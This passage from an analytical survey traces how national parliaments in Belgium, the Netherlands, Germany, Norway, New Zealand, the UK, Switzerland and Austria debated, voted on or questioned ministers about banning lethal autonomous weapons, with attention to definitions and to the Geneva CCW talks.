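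Most of their colleagues voted for the resolution anyway, including all five of the Greens who had co-signed the 2016 proposal and Stéphane Crusnière, who had called the new text a step backwards for the PS. They presumably decided that a weak resolution was better than none. The large majority is therefore good evidence that Belgian parties disliked the idea of killer robots, but not that they agreed on what to prohibit.

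### From the resolution to government policy

In September 2018, only two months after the vote, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said that the Belgian government had ignored the Chamber's call. Belgium had already had one opportunity to speak up for a ban, when government experts met in Geneva at the end of August. Seven months before the vote, the defence ministry had told members of the Chamber that it did not want a ban.

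In 2020, the parties forming a new government promised in their coalition agreement to start an initiative towards an international prohibition. This was a stronger commitment than the resolution because it came from the government itself. The election was probably a large part of the reason. The N-VA had left government and both green parties had joined it, so members who had failed to get their text through a committee now had colleagues in the cabinet.

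Belgium kept the policy after the Greens returned to opposition. It joined the calls for negotiations in Geneva in September 2025 and November 2026. The prime minister in 2025, Bart De Wever of the N-VA, had voted for the resolution in 2018. It is hard to say how much the 2018 vote contributed, but parties from the nationalists to the Greens had endorsed a worldwide ban on use, so a later government could seek one without contradicting its own members' votes.

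Members also returned to the national ban that the Greens had wanted, and a committee of the Chamber held a hearing on adding autonomous weapons to Belgium's law on prohibited weapons. Such a change would apply to the companies and universities that Hellings had worried about. Members would also have to define autonomous weapons themselves, since a court cannot convict a manufacturer of making something the law does not describe.

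### Landmines and cluster munitions

Both sides in the Chamber cited Belgium's early bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Hellings and De Vriendt said Belgium had been the first country to adopt each ban, and that it had led a group of 40 states on landmines together with the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations. The precedent shows that a small country can legislate first and then help to bring about a treaty. However, Belgium had adopted those bans by statute, and in 2018 the governing parties praised the example but declined to legislate.

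Autonomous weapons also differ from landmines. Inspectors can recognise, count and destroy a landmine, but two drones that look identical may differ only in their software, and a soldier may be able to switch one of them between supervised and autonomous modes. Landmines have no civilian use, so banning their production threatened few other industries. Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions could point to people the weapons had maimed, whereas in 2018 most members of the Chamber thought the weapons they were discussing did not yet exist.

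The Greens had better precedents for some of these problems. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, which shows that a weapon can be banned before it has claimed victims. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits a whole class of weapons without ending the civilian chemical industry, and De Vriendt cited it to answer the objection about research. But neither example makes it easier to tell a permitted weapon from a prohibited one when only the software differs.

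The forum also differs. States had concluded the two earlier treaties outside the CCW, and at the hearing Jacqmin cited them to question whether the CCW was the right place for autonomous weapons. The Greens, like Miller and his colleagues, had nevertheless asked for a CCW protocol, and Belgium was still seeking negotiations in the CCW in 2026.

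## Motions, hearings and questions in other national parliaments

In December 2022 the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer, narrowly rejected a motion asking the government to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, outside the CCW if necessary. Three and a half years earlier, every party but one had supported binding international rules on dangerous new weapons. The later motion was much more specific about which weapons it covered and what ministers should do.

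### What the Dutch government means by "fully autonomous"

Dutch policy rests on definitions that two advisory bodies gave the government in 2015. Once people have decided to use an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics, and people can no longer stop the attack. A fully autonomous weapon would run the whole process, from setting the military objective to choosing the place and time. Both definitions appear in *Vragen van het lid Koopmans (VVD) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Koopmans and Blok, 2019), an exchange between a member of parliament and the foreign minister. A drone that a crew sends to hunt tanks over a particular road is at most autonomous. To be fully autonomous, it would also have to decide that tanks on that road were worth attacking.

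Ministers accepted the first kind but rejected the second in advance. They explained why in answers to several parties, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016). Under NATO's six-phase procedure, people choose the target and the weapon and estimate the harm to civilians before launch, then assess the result. If they do this well enough, the weapon can in principle select and attack targets without them. The ministers' advisers called this control in the "wider loop".

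The Dutch Socialist Party (SP) asked whether people should have control when a weapon selects and attacks a target. Ministers said no, since some weapons already chose their own targets. The Dutch forces' Patriot missiles and Goalkeeper, a ship's gun, could operate very autonomously under their crews' supervision. The liberal party D66 passed on an objection from PAX that pre-programmed criteria can quickly go out of date during a battle. The ministers replied that a commander would consider this before launch, and that such a weapon could currently be used lawfully in very few situations. That limit is sensible, but it does not help when something unexpected happens after launch.

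### Does existing law suffice?

A week after the European Parliament's vote in September 2018, Salima Belhaj of D66 asked the Dutch defence minister, Ank Bijleveld-Schouten, whether she would take the lead in outlawing the weapons. The minister replied on 11 October that the government also rejected weapons without meaningful human control, but that she opposed a ban or moratorium on developing autonomous weapons (Belhaj and Bijleveld-Schouten, 2018, *Vragen van het lid Belhaj (D66) aan de Minister van Defensie*).

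One reason was that there was no agreed definition, so it was unclear what a ban would cover. She also feared that regulating artificial intelligence with only weapons in mind would hold back useful civilian work. She added that weapons under meaningful human control could react faster and more precisely than people, reducing the risk to soldiers and civilians.

Her main legal argument was that existing international law was sufficient. Under the laws of war, attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and avoid excessive harm to civilians, whatever weapon they use. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires states to check new weapons against international law, which a committee at the Dutch defence ministry does. Using a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal, so a ban would add little and might prohibit lawful weapons.

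UNA-UK had answered this argument in a briefing the month before. Whether someone is a lawful target often depends on their behaviour, such as an attempt to surrender, and weighing civilian deaths against military advantage takes moral judgement. If the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer all dispute responsibility, they may all escape punishment. UNA-UK pointed out that states had banned mustard gas and cluster munitions instead of relying on prosecutions.

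The government was right that the law applies to these weapons, but the law leaves much unsettled. It requires someone to assess civilian harm before a strike but does not say how far in advance they may do so. Dutch ministers had themselves spent years seeking agreement on what meaningful human control requires. They also had to urge other states to carry out Article 36 reviews at all. The argument about definitions was weaker, because states can negotiate a definition alongside the rules that depend on it.

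### The 2019 motion and what ministers did with it

In April 2019 the Dutch lower house debated the collapse of the INF treaty, under which the United States and Russia had given up intermediate-range missiles. In the debate, Sven Koopmans of the VVD, the prime minister's party, tabled a motion with members of seven other parties. *Motie van het lid Koopmans c.s* (Koopmans, Van Helvert and colleagues, 2019) asked the government to be a "practical and realistic" driving force for a treaty or other binding rules on "new potential weapons of mass destruction". The house adopted it on 14 May, with only the far-right Forum for Democracy (FvD) against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Bericht dat de VS en Rusland hebben aangekondigd het INF-verdrag*, 2019).

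In *Breakthrough*, PAX welcomed the motion as a call for rules on weapons "including autonomous weapons or killer robots". The motion mentions neither, although its sponsor, Koopmans, described it that August as covering drones and killer robots. Its wording made it easy for the foreign minister, Stef Blok, to sidestep the request. He told Koopmans that "weapons of mass destruction" normally covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and that the government was reluctant to extend the term.

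Blok had already written to the house that existing law was sufficient for now and that new technologies were too diverse for a general treaty (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2019). In the same letter, he presented Dutch diplomacy on artificial intelligence, drones and cyber operations as carrying out the motion. Much of that diplomacy concerned voluntary principles, although the house had asked for binding rules.

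Ministers credit the motion with prompting the international dialogue on military AI that the Netherlands began with a summit in The Hague in 2023 (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Ministers van Defensie en van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2025). At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries signed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action".

### A ban becomes government policy

The Dutch government changed its position in June 2022 on the advice of the same two bodies, not because of a vote. It fully accepted their recommendation to seek a ban on fully autonomous weapons, for example in a CCW protocol, and to make the rules for partly autonomous weapons more concrete. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022), the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted to clarify existing law but would not yet endorse a ban.

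Ministers still worried that too broad a definition might extend the ban to Patriot and Goalkeeper, and that too narrow a one would leave it with little practical effect. Their advisers' definition seems too narrow, like the EPP's in the European Parliament, since few armies would want a weapon that sets its own military objectives.

The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022) records that four members debated the new policy with the foreign and defence ministers on 5 October. Jasper van Dijk of the SP, speaking also for Labour, warned that a country such as Russia could veto a treaty in the CCW. Belhaj wanted the Netherlands to start a parallel process with willing countries, because the CCW had already proved unable to deliver.

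Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats (CDA) worried about what would happen if an adversary broke or left a treaty that the Netherlands still obeyed. He gave the INF treaty as an example, and thought the consequences could be worse with autonomous weapons than with mines or cluster bombs. He added that a swarm of drones might be too large and fast for people to stop without autonomous defences. He did not rule out a treaty, but wanted the Netherlands to join one only together with NATO.

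Van Dijk asked whether Boswijk would also leave the treaties on mines and cluster munitions because someone else wanted to use those weapons. Boswijk said he would not. UNA-UK had argued in 2018 that such bans had greatly reduced the use of weapons through stigma, though they had not ended it. This argument is reasonable for weapons an army can do without but less convincing for defences against drone swarms. However, a ban on fully autonomous weapons, as the Dutch advisers defined them, would not cover those defences.

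The foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, said a ban made sense only if nearly every country joined and others could verify compliance. He gave this as his reason for staying in the CCW, even though it was difficult. When Van Dijk asked what members could hold him to, and by when, Hoekstra set no deadline for a treaty but promised to keep raising the subject and to tell members about the coming summit six weeks in advance.

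### The vote of December 2022

Van Dijk tabled his motion with Alexander Hammelburg of D66 on 22 December, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Autonome wapens*. Hoekstra advised members to vote against it because he considered a ban on "all" autonomous weapons unwise and, for the moment, unachievable. But the motion called for a ban only on fully autonomous weapons, which was already his government's policy. Its additions to that policy were urgency and a willingness to leave the CCW.

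| | 2019 motion | 2022 motion |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "New potential weapons of mass destruction", with no examples | Fully autonomous weapon systems |
| Request | Treaty or other binding rules, as broadly supported and far-reaching as possible | Treaty banning the weapons, pursued with great urgency |
| Forum | Not specified | Outside the CCW if necessary |
| Result | Adopted, with one party against | Rejected |

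The house voted the same day. The Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Autonome wapens* (2022) lists the parties in favour but not their seats. Based on the seats each party held at the time, the vote was 74 for and 76 against. D66 supported the motion although it was in government and held the defence ministry. The VVD, the CDA and two smaller Christian parties, all co-sponsors of the 2019 motion, voted against. FvD, the only party to oppose that motion, voted in favour this time.

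Those four parties may not have changed their minds. In 2019 they could support a treaty without deciding which weapons it should cover or what to do if Russia refused. The 2022 motion required them to answer the second question, and Hoekstra's objection gave members who disliked the answer another reason to vote no.

In December 2024 the house adopted a milder motion by Olger van Dijk of the centrist NSC, which asked the government to keep leading the dialogue on military AI and to reach international norms "if possible". The Netherlands chaired the expert group in Geneva from 2024 until 2026. Ministers wrote in December 2025 that the states developing or using the weapons should be part of any further work there. In May 2026 the defence minister told two D66 members that new agreements needed the participation of states developing the most advanced AI (Jagtenberg, El Boujdaini and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius,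 2026, *Vragen van de leden Jagtenberg en El Boujdaini (beiden D66)*). In the same answers, her ministry said it was seeking contact with a new Ukrainian military AI centre.

### Germany

Germany's main commitments came from coalition agreements, which are contracts between governing parties, not acts of parliament. The 2018 agreement between the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons beyond human control and called for their worldwide *Ächtung* (proscription). The next coalition agreement, between the Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, is quoted in a Green party paper. It rejected lethal systems "entirely" removed from human control and promised to pursue their international *Ächtung*.

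The German word *Ächtung* can mean a legal ban or a collective condemnation without legal force. The Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB) could therefore say that both the Stop Killer Robots campaign and the German government were pressing for an *Ächtung*, although the campaign wanted a treaty and the government proposed a political declaration.

In June 2019 the Greens, then in opposition, introduced a motion asking the Bundestag to support a UN treaty banning autonomous weapons (Keul, Brugger and colleagues, 2019, *Für einen VN-Verbotsvertrag*). The Greens held fewer than a tenth of the seats, so the motion needed votes from the governing parties. That September, the government instead joined France and dozens of other states in endorsing a declaration.

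A declaration was a practical first step because states could endorse it without the consent of every CCW member, but nothing obliged them to take further steps.

Members also had expert advice from TAB, whose report the Bundestag published as an official paper, *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), in October 2020. TAB's English summary, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020), described weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention as on the verge of becoming reality. TAB set out the hoped-for military and humanitarian benefits alongside the ethical and legal objections. The summary also records that experts discussed the report at a public event in the Bundestag.

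In June 2021, the Left party's motion *Projekt Luftkampfsystem FCAS stoppen* (Pflüger, Neu and colleagues, 2021) called for an end to German work on FCAS, a planned European air combat system with partly autonomous features. It described the project as Germany's entry into autonomous warfare. The government kept funding it. Members of parliament can vote on such spending regardless of the outcome of the talks in Geneva, but this motion would have stopped the whole air combat system, not just its autonomous functions.

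The Greens ran the foreign ministry from December 2021 until 2025, but the coalition agreement did not mention the treaty they had demanded. Germany's position remains ambiguous. It joined the call for negotiations in September 2025 but did not back a binding protocol at the November 2026 conference.

### Norway and New Zealand

On 21 June 2018 the leader of Norway's Christian Democrats asked the foreign minister what the government was doing to develop political and legal rules to preserve meaningful human control. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the party saw an urgent need for an international agreement on fully autonomous weapons. The party gained more influence when it joined the government in January 2019.

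Norway could also act as an investor, through its large state pension fund. In June 2020 a government-appointed committee advised adding lethal autonomous weapons to the products for which the fund can exclude a company. The revised guidelines of 2021 named nuclear weapons, cluster munitions and several others, but not autonomous weapons. Excluding companies that make autonomous weapons would not require a treaty, but the fund would have to decide which companies make them, and many components also have civilian uses. On the treaty itself, Norway was among the 42 states in 2025.

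The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots used the European Parliament's vote to press its own government. In *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), published two days after the vote, the campaign asked ministers to support immediate treaty negotiations and to develop a policy leading to a national law against developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons.

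The Labour government adopted the first demand as policy in November 2021, when the disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced that New Zealand would seek new international law to ban and regulate autonomous weapons. This was a cabinet decision, so a later cabinet could have reversed it without asking parliament. But the National-led government that took office in 2023 joined the call for negotiations in 2025, and New Zealand was among the seven states that proposed starting them in November 2026.

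### The British definition

In the United Kingdom, members argued with ministers about what counted as autonomous. In 2017 the defence ministry defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent". A munition that recognises human shapes and dives at them would not meet this definition, because it cannot understand intent. The government said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but under this definition that assurance ruled out little.

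In April 2018 a House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence found the British government's definition of autonomous weapons "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked for a new one by December. In June the defence ministry replied that it had no plans to change the definition. UNA-UK found this hard to reconcile with a minister's statement, seven months earlier, that the task was to reach an internationally agreed definition. UNA-UK welcomed a British paper that August on the human control that should apply to weapons, though Britain still opposed a mandate to negotiate.

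A second Lords committee returned to the problem in December 2023, in its report *Proceed with Caution*. It proposed a definition based on what a weapon does once activated, and asked the government to adopt one. Ministers declined in early 2024. They could reasonably fear that a definition would fix Britain's negotiating position too early, but without one members could hardly test the government's assurances about weapons it said it would not build.

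The 2025 defence review added a warning that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. The armed forces minister, Luke Pollard, called compliance with international humanitarian law "absolutely essential", and the government still considered the CCW sufficient. According to UNA-UK, campaigners at a meeting in Westminster that year called for the kind of leadership that had produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. The speakers also agreed that an operator with only seconds to approve a target does not have meaningful control. Many definitions would not cover this case, because a human formally makes the decision.

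### Switzerland and Austria

In June 2018 two members of the Swiss parliament, Beat Flach of the Green Liberals and Chantal Galladé of the Social Democrats, each submitted an interpellation about air defence systems that Switzerland was considering buying. They asked whether the shortlisted systems could identify and attack targets without a human confirming the attack. A government can answer this question without defining autonomy, and members learn more from the answer than they would from a general assurance.

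Austria's government already favoured binding law, so its parliament had less to change. Following a motion in 2021, members of all five parties in the lower house sponsored another on the international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons and the risks of integrating AI into nuclear weapons. The house took it up on 17 April 2024, according to the Nationalrat's *Internationale Regeln für KI-gestützte Waffensysteme* (2024). Because the motion had sponsors from every party, the debate was unlikely to affect the outcome. Twelve days later, Austria opened a conference in Vienna that drew 144 states, according to Stop Killer Robots, and its diplomats could show that the opposition also supported the policy.
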